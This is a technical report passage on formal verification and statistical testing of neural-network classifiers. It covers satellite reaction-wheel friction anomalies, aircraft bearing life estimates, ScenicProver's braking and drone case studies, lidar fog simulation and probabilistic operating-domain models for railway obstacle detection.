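Here f<sup>d</sup> is dry friction, which doesn't depend on speed, f<sup>v</sup> is the coefficient of viscous friction, which grows with speed, and ν is noise. Anomaly A raises the dry friction and anomaly B raises the viscous friction, so the software can detect both by comparing averages with thresholds. Anomalies C and D show up as sudden jumps in dry friction, and the software uses two small neural networks to classify them.

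These networks take histograms computed from the readings, not the readings themselves. The software first splits the recording wherever the dry friction jumps and estimates the friction in each stretch. Suppose the estimates are 1.0, 1.4, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The rise of 0.4 and the equal fall after it are typical of anomaly C, so the software records a jump of 0.4 in a histogram for C. It records the remaining jumps of 0.2 and 0.3 in a histogram for D. Each network takes one histogram and returns "no anomaly" or an urgency level from 1 to 3.

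Both networks have only ten hidden neurons, so the verifier Marabou always reaches a definite answer about them. But engineers describe disturbances in the readings, such as "half a percent of noise", while Marabou takes a range for each bar of the histogram. Longuet and colleagues know of no tool that can analyse the Python code that turns readings into histograms. The car example has the same embedding gap, but there the conversion is one line of arithmetic rather than a long program.

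### An envelope around ten altered copies

Longuet and colleagues define the input region by sampling. They make ten disturbed copies of one recording and compute a histogram from each. For each bar, they note the lowest and highest values among the ten. The input region, which they call an envelope, contains every histogram whose bars all lie within these limits. Marabou then searches the envelope for a histogram that gets a different label from the original.

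In one example, they added Gaussian noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude to a recording with anomaly C at urgency 1 (C1). Marabou searched the envelope and found a histogram that the network labels C2.

The envelope may leave out histograms that the disturbance can produce. If a bar's height varies continuously, the chance that an eleventh random copy falls outside the range of the first ten is 2/11, or 18%, for that bar alone. But Longuet and colleagues found that using 100 copies widened the envelope by only about 2%, so most of the missing histograms are probably close to the edge. They chose ten copies because 100 took about nine times as much computation.

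The envelope can also contain histograms that no recording would produce. When noise pushes a jump from one bar into the next, one bar falls as the other rises, but the envelope allows both to be high at once. The bars for anomaly D are relative frequencies, which must add up to 1, but the published definition of the envelope doesn't require this. Marabou accepts any linear condition, so adding it would be easy and would remove some false alarms.

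Because the envelope misses some histograms, a successful proof is not a worst-case guarantee for the disturbed recordings. A developer could estimate the fraction it misses by disturbing the recording another 300 times. If all 300 new histograms fell inside the envelope, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such histograms lie outside it. The claim would then combine a statistical guarantee about the noise with a proof about the network.

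### Six disturbances

Experts on the wheels helped choose the disturbances. Three are random noise with a Gaussian, uniform or Poisson distribution. The others are a slow drift (as from an ageing sensor), a change in the scale of the whole signal, and missing readings (as from a communication fault). For missing readings, Longuet and colleagues removed between 0.1% and 50% of the recording. They increased each of the other disturbances up to a limit beyond which the networks always failed. For the change of scale, this limit was a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, equivalent to a 10% change.

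The networks were fairly robust to drift, and removing up to half of the readings made little difference for most classes. They were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian or Poisson noise. Under strong Poisson noise, Marabou could find a "no anomaly" histogram in the envelopes of up to 100% of the anomalous recordings. This may be partly due to how the noise was defined. Poisson noise is never negative, so it also shifts the whole signal upwards. If the wheel reverses direction, this shift looks like a sudden change in dry friction, because dry friction changes sign with the direction and the shift does not.

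Changing the scale by more than 2% often changed the urgency level, but the networks still usually detected an anomaly. The change makes every friction jump larger or smaller, which can move it to a neighbouring bar. A new urgency level is a mistake if the cause is a faulty amplifier, because the wheel is no worse than before, but a higher level may be correct if the jumps really are larger. Of the six disturbances, this one comes closest to breaking the requirement that the correct answer stay the same throughout the region.

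### Constraints for a whole class

Longuet and colleagues also looked for regions that don't depend on any single recording. For each class, they collected the histograms from correctly classified recordings and took the highest value of each bar as its limit. The resulting regions overlapped too much, so they added a limit on the weighted sum, in which each bar's height is multiplied by its position:

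$$W = \sum_i i \, h_i$$

For example, bars of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first three positions give 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7. Larger jumps raise the sum. For the class without anomaly C, they also needed limits on the average height of three and of four neighbouring bars. Marabou then proved that every histogram within the limits gets the intended label:

| Class | Range of the weighted sum | Example histograms left out |
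|---|---|---|
| No anomaly C | 0.51 to 1 | 4 (1.3%) |
| C1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | 30 (11%) |
| C3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | none |

They found no constraints that worked for C2 or for any class of anomaly D. C2 lies between two other urgency levels, and the D network often confuses neighbouring levels. It correctly classifies 79.7% of D2 and 85.6% of D3 recordings, compared with at least 98% for every level of C. Simple limits probably can't separate classes that the network separates poorly.

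The three proofs are easier to use than the envelopes. Software on the satellite can compute a new histogram and check whether it meets the constraints, so the Python code needs no proof and nobody has to guess how noisy the readings were. If the histogram meets them, the proof guarantees which label the network will give, but not that the label matches the state of the wheel. A few comparisons could therefore replace the network for these histograms. The network is needed for the rest, which have no such guarantee.

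The limits are also only as realistic as the recordings they are based on. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same task, used labelled data from a detailed simulator at the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. The limits therefore very probably describe simulated wheels, and a wheel in orbit might produce histograms that the simulator never does.

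The same paper contains a model that could define the region more directly. In this model, a bearing has several possible configurations, for example with or without oil in a certain gap. The model draws a configuration, how long it lasts, and a friction value that holds until the next change. It then moves to a neighbouring configuration and repeats these steps. If the friction is 0.9 for 400 readings, 1.3 for the next 150, and then 0.9 again, the model produces the matching rise and fall of anomaly C.

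That model is already a small probabilistic program for friction histories. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues used it to design the classifier, but Longuet and colleagues did not use it to define a region of inputs. All six disturbances in the Longuet paper alter the recorded signal. The model could also vary the bearing, which would test the networks on wheels that differ from those in the data.

### Hand-set ranges for aircraft bearings

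The Collins RUL benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 uses much simpler regions. Its networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which describes a joint project of Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), identifies the parts as mechanical bearings and says that maintenance crews on the ground use the estimates.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark has three networks and 62 problems, with three kinds of property. The robustness properties change 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40% and leave the others fixed. The monotonicity properties shift readings by 5% to 20% in one direction. The "if-then" properties give a range for each input and require the estimated life to fall within an expected range. The figures for the first two kinds have been the same since at least 2022, when *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks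 Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) listed them.

An engineer can understand these ranges immediately, unlike limits on the bars of a friction histogram. But the networks have 400 to 800 inputs, so even 16 changed readings are at most 4% of them. The inputs are readings over time, and a faulty sensor will often be wrong for a long stretch. A region with 16 changed readings may therefore cover a few brief glitches but miss a sensor that reads 5% too high for the whole flight. The satellite study handles such faults better because its drift and change of scale affect the entire recording. However, Collins's ranges define the region exactly, so a proof covers all of it.

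*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) deals with the length of the recording differently, by adding noise to the inputs for 100 consecutive time steps. It checks networks that estimate battery charge and turbine life. The paper calls the result global robustness, but in this report's terms it is local robustness at 100 neighbouring points, which is little evidence of robustness for a battery in a different condition.

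The monotonicity properties help when nobody knows the exact answer. An engineer may not know how many hours a bearing has left after its vibration rises by 10%, but can be fairly sure that number should not go up. Such a property can allow large changes in the input, because the correct answer may also change, as long as it moves in the right direction.

### Sensor errors in a braking system

Both the histograms and the bearing data start from recordings. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a program in Scenic, the language for laying out road scenes, and adds models of the sensors' errors. The tool bounds how often a whole system meets a safety requirement. The bound does not cover a classifier's label, and the system in the main example estimates a distance instead of choosing a class.

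The example is an automatic emergency brake, which must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Three sensors measure the distance, and the system uses the median of their readings. The program knows the true distance and adds an error for each sensor:

| Sensor | Error in the program | Assumed accurate to 0.1 metres when |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sometimes reads too far, more often for narrow cars | The car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide |
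| Laser | Sometimes reads too near in rain or snow | The air is clear |
| Camera | Small Gaussian error | Never |

The last column stands for guarantees that the sensors' manufacturers might give. When both conditions hold, the median must also be within 0.1 metres of the truth, whatever the camera reads. Vin and colleagues proved this in the proof-checking language Lean. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the radar reads 20.08, the laser 19.95 and the camera 35, the median is 20.08. The radar and laser readings always lie between 19.9 and 20.1 under these conditions, so the median must too.

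The conditions hold in about 35% of the scenes that the program generates. For the other 65%, such as a narrow car in the rain, Vin and colleagues rely on simulation. If s is the share of scenes covered by the proof and p is the success rate in the others, the overall rate is at least

$$s \times 1 + (1-s)\times p$$

The simulations in the uncovered scenes gave a lower bound of 93.34% for p, at 99.9% confidence. With s at 35%, the overall bound would be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9334, or 95.67%.

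ScenicProver uses a slightly different calculation that doesn't require knowing s exactly. It draws scenes from the whole program and checks the weather and the width of the car in front to see whether the proof covers each one. If the proof covers a scene, the tool counts it as a success without simulating it. In eight hours, it counted 1,876 scenes this way and simulated another 3,643, of which 197 failed. That makes 5,322 successes in 5,519 scenes, or 96.43%, and an exact formula for such counts gives a lower bound of 95.59%.

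In the last step, Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99% of cases. If the perception fails in at most 4.41% of cases and the brakes in at most 1%, at least one of them fails in at most 5.41%. The system is therefore safe in at least 94.59% of cases, at 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of testing gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence.

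### Two sets of test counts that disagree

Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but according to the published details, they calculated it by counting how often the distance estimate was ever wrong by more than 0.1 metres, then subtracting the same 1% for the brakes. Most errors of that size wouldn't cause a collision. If they had counted how often the simulated car came within 5 metres of the one in front, the baseline might have been considerably higher.

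The counts also seem to conflict. Both analyses draw scenes from the same program, so they should find about the same failure rate, and the proof should only reduce the uncertainty. If no failures occur in the scenes covered by the proof, the overall failure rate is 197 in 5,519, or 3.6%. But the baseline test found 220 failures in 3,594 scenes, or 6.1%. The difference is more than five standard errors, too large to be due to chance.

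One explanation is that the simulated sensors are sometimes wrong by more than 0.1 metres even when the assumed guarantees apply. The failure rate in the supposedly safe scenes would then be about 7.5%, higher than in the others. Another is that the two tests used different settings. Simulating 300 of the supposedly safe scenes would help settle the matter, because about 22 would fail at a rate of 7.5% and none would fail if the guarantee were valid.

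This matters for the comparison because the higher success rate accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 points gained, and reduced uncertainty for only half a point. Vin and colleagues also report that their method achieves a better bound in 15 minutes than the baseline does in eight hours, a result that depends on the same difference.

### A drone beside a wall

The second example doesn't have this problem. A drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the ground, but move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position with satellite navigation and with a camera system that tracks features on the ground. The program draws the quality of satellite reception once per flight and the measurement errors at every time step. With poor reception, a satellite reading can be off by up to 1.5 metres. In strong wind, the drone tilts and the camera system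 loses track of the ground.

Vin and colleagues assume both position estimates are within 0.3 metres of the truth when reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. They add further limits on the wind and an assumption about how well the drone follows commands, then prove that the drone stays safe under these conditions. The conditions hold in 53% of the flights, so they can use all their simulations for the other 47%.

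Nothing failed in either analysis. If n flights in a row succeed, the lower bound on the success rate at 99.9% confidence is

$$p \ge 0.001^{1/n}$$

In eight hours, the baseline simulated 1,752 flights, which gives 99.61%. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as proved, for a total of 3,718, which gives 99.81%. The proof roughly doubled the number of flights that counted and halved the highest failure rate the test could not rule out, from one flight in 256 to one in about 540.

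Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the brake by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof mechanically, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. This makes the method much more practical, but people who know the hardware still have to supply the assumptions about the sensors.

### The assumptions behind the two bounds

In the braking example, the camera system is supposed to contain a neural network, but the program replaces its output with the true distance plus Gaussian noise. No image reaches a network in any of the tests. The noise also doesn't depend on the weather, although rain that confuses a laser could easily blur a camera image.

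The direction of the errors also helps the system, because in the program a failing radar reads too far and a failing laser reads too near. If both fail at once, the median is the camera's reading, which is usually close to the true distance. For example, if the radar reads 31 metres, the laser 12 and the camera 20.03, the median is 20.03, and the system works with two of its three sensors broken. If heavy spray made both the radar and the laser read too near, the median would be wrong, so a real test of the design should include failures in the same direction.

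The drone's errors are also easy to handle, because the program draws new ones at every time step. The drone takes the median of its two current estimates and its previous one, which removes most isolated bad readings. But a wall can reflect satellite signals for as long as the drone flies beside it, and the filter would eventually let a lasting error through. The controller also aims to keep the drone 3.2 metres from the wall, so even a lasting satellite error of 1.5 metres would leave it 0.7 metres outside the forbidden zone. This may be why none of the flights failed.

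Vin and colleagues also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, so they multiply the confidence levels: 0.999 × 0.999 is about 0.998. This assumption makes almost no difference, because even if the two pieces were related, the chance that either is wrong would be at most 0.001 + 0.001, leaving a confidence of at least 0.998. The assumed guarantees matter much more. If the laser's data sheet overstates its performance in clear air, the tool will count failures as successes in a third of the scenes.

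A footnote limits the results to the simulated system and leaves the simulation gap to future work. *Case Study* (2019) measured such a gap for a small racing car that steers through a hallway with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The paper verified the car's neural controller using a model of the lidar, then drove the real car through a hallway of the same dimensions. The real hallway had reflective surfaces, and a beam that bounces off one of them can make it seem that nothing is there. The lidar model left out this effect, which was enough to make the verified result unreliable. Roughly 10% of the runs were unsafe even with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and there were more crashes when they were uncovered.

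### Fog, radar echoes and heartbeats

Physics can also define regions for networks that classify lidar data. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) turns a real scan from clear weather into one that the sensor would have recorded in fog. Each beam weakens on its way to an object and back, so an object at distance d returns a signal of

$$i_{\text{fog}} = i \, e^{-2\alpha d}$$

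where i is the signal in clear weather and α describes the density of the fog. At an α of 0.03 per metre, a person can see about 100 metres, and a car 40 metres away returns only 9% of its usual signal. The fog also reflects some light itself. If that reflection is stronger than the one from the car, the program moves the point to where the fog reflected the beam, which may be just in front of the sensor.

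A norm ball would not include such a scan, because some points move by tens of metres. A range for α is enough to define the physical region, and an engineer can convert that range into visibility. Several detectors trained on the simulated fog also became more robust in real fog.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) applies the same fog model to networks that label every point in a scan, for example as road or car. For snow, it draws individual flakes according to a snowfall rate in millimetres per hour. Among work on lidar, radar and heart signals, this comes closest to using physics to define a classifier's input region in units people use. The benchmark measures performance at chosen settings, so it does not prove robustness for every fog density in a range. In principle, a verifier could treat α as one more input, like the aircraft's position in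 the runway generator.

People can't easily judge whether a cloud of points looks like snow, so *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) trained a network to tell real snowy scans from clear ones. Its accuracy was 99.11% with real snow and 97.13% with simulated snow. The paper presents this as evidence that the simulated snow is natural. The result shows that the simulation shares some features with real snow, but a crude imitation might share them too. A more demanding test would be to train a network to tell real snow from simulated snow and see whether it does better than chance. The human judges of the handwritten characters did a similar task.

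The regions available for radar are narrower. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) considers radar pictures taken from the air. An attacker on the ground can place reflecting objects near a vehicle but can't edit pixels, and a physical model of the reflections determines which pictures are possible. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) uses small shifts in time to test classifiers that recognise movements, such as those of people or drones. These shifts arise naturally when a recording starts slightly early or late.

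The most detailed programs generate heart recordings (ECGs). *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) describes a program that draws random parameters for a simulated heart and computes the resulting signal. Some signals are physiologically implausible, so the program checks, among other things, whether the electrical wave passes through the parts of the heart in the right order, and can reject the signal if it does not. Scenic uses the same method to discard overlapping cars.

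Cardiologists can also judge ECGs by eye, which people cannot do with most sensor signals. In tests for *MedalCare-XL* (2022), a collection of 16,900 simulated ECGs, cardiologists tried to tell simulated recordings from real ones. *Female anatomies disguise ECG abnormalities following myocardial infarction* (2025) compared 8,600 simulated ECGs from 1,720 heart anatomies with recordings from patients. Researchers have mainly used such simulators to study the heart or to train classifiers, as *SimGANs* (2020) did with a set of differential equations for the heartbeat. The same simulators could supply an input distribution for a classifier, with parameters that a cardiologist can check.

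## Obstacles on a railway: giving the operating domain its probabilities

In most of the cases so far, the author of a program decided by judgement how often each kind of input appears. That decision can change a test result even when the classifier's answers stay the same. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer in Germany wants 90% accuracy. Two testers choose 1,000 pictures each:

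| Pictures chosen by | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Ratio of dogs to cats in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, though neither made a mistake in marking the answers.

Wiesbrock works for ITPower Solutions, a Berlin testing company, and so has a commercial interest in the method. The report applies the method to automatic train operation, where a camera system must detect obstacles near the track. It builds a probability model of the operating domain but gives no test results for any detector.

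### From a list of conditions to a joint distribution

The model starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their attributes. Each attribute has a few classes, such as "cold" or "warm" for temperature. A cell is a combination of one class from each attribute. Four classes for sun, five for temperature and four for wind already give 80 cells, and adding seven times of day gives 560. Nobody could fill in and maintain that many probabilities by hand for a whole railway.

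The author therefore gives each attribute only its overall frequency, ignoring the others. Wiesbrock's figures for the weather are merely illustrative:

| Attribute | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Position of the sun | dark 40%, low 10%, middle 35%, high 15% |
| Temperature | very cold 5%, cold 15%, chilly 40%, warm 30%, hot 10% |
| Wind | quiet 20%, weak 25%, medium 45%, strong 10% |

If sun and temperature were independent, 4% of all scenes would be hot and dark, and only 1.5% would be hot with a high sun. The author corrects this by stating a dependency, here that temperature rises with the sun. An algorithm then looks for the joint distribution that follows the dependency as closely as the overall frequencies allow. For a simple rising relationship, it can work up both lists from the bottom. The dark scenes, 40% of the total, use up all the very cold and cold weather and half of the chilly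 weather. The low sun gets the next 10%, and so on:

| | Very cold | Cold | Chilly | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 5% | 15% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 10% | 25% | 0 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 10% |

Every row and column still adds up to its overall frequency. But the table is too rigid, because it has no warm nights at all. A noise setting β loosens it. The algorithm gives the cell in row i and column j a starting weight of

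$$w_{ij} = e^{-\beta (i-j)^2}$$

and rescales the rows and columns until the totals are right again. A very large β gives the table above, and a β of zero makes sun and temperature independent. For a curved relationship, such as temperature over the course of a day, the author supplies the curve and the algorithm keeps the probability as close to it as possible.

Logical rules work similarly. Suppose it snows in 5% of scenes, and a rule allows snow only in the 20% of scenes that are cold or very cold. The algorithm puts all the snow into those scenes, so it snows in a quarter of them. Without the rule, four out of five snowy scenes would be chilly, warm or hot. If the author had entered 25% for snow, the rule could not hold, because only 20% of scenes are cold enough. The algorithm would keep the overall frequencies and let at least 5% of scenes break the rule, so an author should check the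 finished model for impossible weather.

The overall frequencies of sun and temperature leave 12 of the table's 20 numbers free, and the dependency and the noise setting determine those 12. Wiesbrock suggests choosing β to match the correlation in real data. The method also assumes that two attributes that depend on a third are independent once the third is fixed. For example, it treats wind and temperature as independent at a given time of day. This could easily be wrong, because a storm can bring wind and cold together at any hour.

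### The railway model

The railway model picks a type of line at random (urban 10% of the time, freight 40%) and builds a track from three to seven sections. High-speed lines tend to get longer, straighter sections. It then adds signals, two road crossings, a station, a wood, a train and two cars. Each random choice first gives a class and then an exact value within it. For example, the program might pick "fast", which means 50 to 150 km/h, and then 87 km/h.

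The result is a distribution over scenes, like the one a Scenic program defines. Wiesbrock's algorithm, however, preserves the overall frequency of every attribute, which Scenic's rejection sampling does not. The frequencies also appear in a diagram that a customer can read and dispute.

The published model is only a sketch. Cars don't slow down as they approach a crossing, and each speed class is equally likely. Apart from the train, only cars move. The model gives no probability for a person or a fallen tree on the track, which an obstacle detector most needs to recognise. Their frequencies are also much harder to look up than those of wind speeds.

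### The number of tests

A probability model allows a tester to calculate when to stop. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the developer expects. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for the number of tests:

$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_a\sqrt{p(1-p)} + z_b\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p)^2}$$

The numbers z<sub>a</sub> and z<sub>b</sub> depend on how often the tester is willing to reject a system that is as good as expected, and to accept one whose failure rate is at the limit. With a limit of 1%, an expected rate of 0.5%, and error chances of 5% and 1%, z<sub>a</sub> is 1.645, z<sub>b</sub> is 2.326, and n is about 4,830. Wiesbrock also mentions a system that detects people on the tracks 99.9999% of the time. Verifying that rate would take about 49 million tests, with the same error chances and an expected failure rate that is again half the limit.

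The second error is the dangerous one, and a test plan can easily leave it too likely. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) consider a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. Their plan has 9,326 tests and allows 513 failures. A system with a failure rate of 5.5%, the upper limit of the claim, would pass about half the time, and one at 5.6% would pass about a third of the time.

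### What "representative" assumes within a cell

The model specifies how often each cell appears but little about the inputs inside it. Wiesbrock therefore assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout a cell, and recommends dividing cells until this is likely to be true. For example, if a detector's miss rate for cars in the class "fast" rises steadily from 1% at 50 km/h to 5% at 150 km/h, sampling speeds evenly from the class gives a failure rate of 3%. If most of the real cars drive at about 60 km/h, the true rate is closer to 1.4%, and correcting the frequency of the whole cell cannot remove the error.

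Wiesbrock concedes that refining the cells systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. The example of the cats and dogs suggests that a bad approximation can be worse than none. A tester who knew nothing about the population and used equal numbers would measure 90%, 0.7 points from the true figure. One who wrongly estimated that 90% of the animals were cats would measure 94%.

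Some evidence suggests that rough estimates can work. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe a classifier trained on PETA, a collection of pedestrian pictures labelled with attributes. The developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%, but test pictures spread evenly over the combinations of attributes gave a clearly different result. Matching the overall frequency of each attribute brought the result much closer to the developer's figure, and adding dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. Using the researchers' own estimates of the frequencies instead of those from the collection made little difference. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, likewise found that the mix of test data strongly affects measured accuracy.

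But the test pictures in the PETA experiment came from the classifier's training data. The experiment shows that a suitable mix can reproduce the developer's figure, which may be wrong for pedestrians on a real street.

### Matching recordings to a program

Recordings offer a more independent check. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, developed a method that determines whether a Scenic program could have produced a given recording. It uses the recording's labels, which list each object's position, heading, lane and possible actions at every moment. A recording matches if two conditions hold for some stretch of a chosen length:

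- Each object in the program corresponds to a different object of the same type in the recording, which may also contain others.
- The stretch begins with a scene the program could generate, and every recorded action is one the program allows at that moment.

The algorithm turns each object's behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of actions and the conditions for switching between them. A solver proposes which recorded object has which role. The algorithm then steps through the recording and keeps every state consistent with the recorded actions. If an object has no states left, the algorithm tries a later stretch of the recording, and eventually another assignment of roles.

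In one example, the program describes a car that follows its lane but changes lanes when a stationary car ahead is closer than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres. The recording has five moments. The moving car follows its lane at distances of 20 and 14 metres, changes lanes at 10 and 6.0 metres, and follows its lane again at 1.4 metres. This matches the program, which allows only lane following at 20 metres but either action at the other four distances, because the threshold could be larger or smaller than each of them. If the two cars' roles are swapped, the match fails because the stationary car would have to be driving.

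Kim and colleagues tested the method on four traffic scenarios, with five 20-second street videos for each, and compared it with two general-purpose AI models:

| Method | Correct out of 20 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching algorithm | 16 | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 41.2 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 | 9 | 6.3 seconds |

The comparison favours the algorithm, which received labels with exact positions and lanes, while the models had to work from the images and also identify which object filled each role. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The algorithm's four errors came from wrong labels. In one video, the action-labelling software recorded a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when it was only turning left. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm always gives the right answer for the labels it receives.

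Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects, the search may have to check 40,320 assignments, and it exceeded its ten-second limit.

The method's main purpose is to test the simulation gap. If a detector fails on scenes rendered from a program, engineers can find matching recordings and check whether it fails on those too, without staging the scene on a test track.

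A match shows that the program allows a recording, even if it makes that recording very unlikely. Checking the probabilities requires counting. Wiesbrock proposes comparing the model's frequencies and correlations with those in labelled data. If the sun were high in 21% of 1,000 randomly chosen recordings, for example, the model's 15% would be off by more than five standard errors. Counting matches could also check the probabilities of whole scenarios. If none of 400 randomly chosen clips matched a program, its scenario would very probably occur in fewer than 0.75% of such clips.

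### Representative tests and stress tests

Whether tests should follow the operating frequencies is debatable, even if those frequencies are known perfectly. Wiesbrock argues that one failed test does not show that an AI system is defective, because such systems will always make some mistakes. On this view, only the failure rate in use matters, and estimating it requires representative tests. But these tests mostly repeat ordinary situations, so very rare failures are as hard to measure as they were with the handwritten characters. Stress tests find failures quickly by concentrating on dangerous situations, but their raw failure rate is almost useless for estimating the failure rate in normal use.

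Reweighting, or importance sampling, connects the two. If an input x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, each failure counts p(x)/q(x) times:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_k)}{q(x_k)}\,\mathrm{fail}(x_k)$$

Here fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The second tester of the cat-and-dog classifier could have used this to correct the 86%. Weighting each dog picture by 0.48 and each cat picture by 5.7 gives 90.7%. But this result depends heavily on the 100 cat pictures, so the 1,000 pictures give an estimate only about as precise as 450 representative ones would.

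With a better choice of tests, reweighting can reduce the uncertainty instead. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of scenes on a railway, and a detector fails in 10% of foggy scenes and 0.01% of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.11%. The table compares three ways to divide 10,000 tests:

| Tests in fog | Expected failures | Raw failure rate | After reweighting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (representative) | 11 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.032 points |
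| 2,300 | 231 | 2.3% | 0.11% | 0.013 points |
| 9,000 | 900 | 9.0% | 0.11% | 0.032 points |

The second row is the best possible division, known as Neyman allocation. It is as precise as about 60,000 representative tests and also produces 231 failures for engineers to study. For a cell with frequency φ and failure rate μ, the number of tests is proportional to

$$\varphi\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, but their published formula leaves out the square root. Without it, the formula gives the result in the third row, which is no more precise than representative testing. The failure rates are unknown at the start, so a tester needs to run random tests first to estimate them.

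### When reweighting breaks down

A stress test has to include every situation in which a failure could occur. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states this as a formal condition, and Wiesbrock likewise requires test data for every cell that occurs in the domain. Suppose the detector also fails in half of the scenes with the sun directly ahead, which make up 1% of all scenes. If the stress test leaves them out, the estimate stays at 0.11% when the true rate is about 0.6%, and the results don't reveal the error. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes combining several test distributions to cover each known kind of danger, but this doesn't help with unknown ones.

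Large weights are a problem even if no situation is missing. If a cell makes up 10% of real scenes but only 10 of the 10,000 tests, each of those tests counts 100 times, so a single failure among them raises the estimate by one percentage point.

Weights also multiply across attributes. For example, a domain might have 20 independent attributes, each with two equally common classes, and a stress test might pick the harder class of each 80% of the time. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 such tests are equivalent to only one or two representative ones for estimating an average over the whole domain. Good stress tests therefore change the frequencies of only the few attributes that matter. Finding them can take a lot of work, because importance sampling needs many examples of failures to learn where they occur, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical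 Systems* (2020).

The hardest problem is a wrong frequency. If fog occurs in 2% of scenes instead of 1%, the failure rate is 0.21% instead of 0.11%. That error is about eight times the standard error in the second row of the table, and more tests would not reduce it. Reporting each condition separately, as with SqueezeDet's results on rainy nights, lets readers recalculate the average with a corrected frequency.

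An average is sometimes the wrong requirement. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, it misses about one person in 100 million overall, which meets the required average. Wiesbrock argues that the limit must apply to each group separately, so the tester needs enough tests for each. The same reasoning could apply to fog, because detecting people reliably in sunshine does not protect someone on the track in fog.

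### What regulators require

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless road vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules give manufacturers considerable freedom in how they test, but require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under the draft, manufacturers had to describe the operating domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Such a description is close to Wiesbrock's ontology, but a list of conditions does not show how common each one is.

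In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, published the meeting notes and reports that a guidance document on interpreting the rules was still a draft in September, with a vote expected in March 2027. The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios". "Relevant" could mean common or dangerous, so a manufacturer would be wise to test both kinds of scenario.

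None of these rules covers trains, but monitoring in service would help a railway too. The UN draft required manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events and update their list of hazards with what they learned. Trains in service encounter fog, low sun and obstacles at their true frequencies, so their records could correct the model's figures. The records would have to include uneventful journeys, because it is impossible to tell from incidents alone how often a detector worked in fog.
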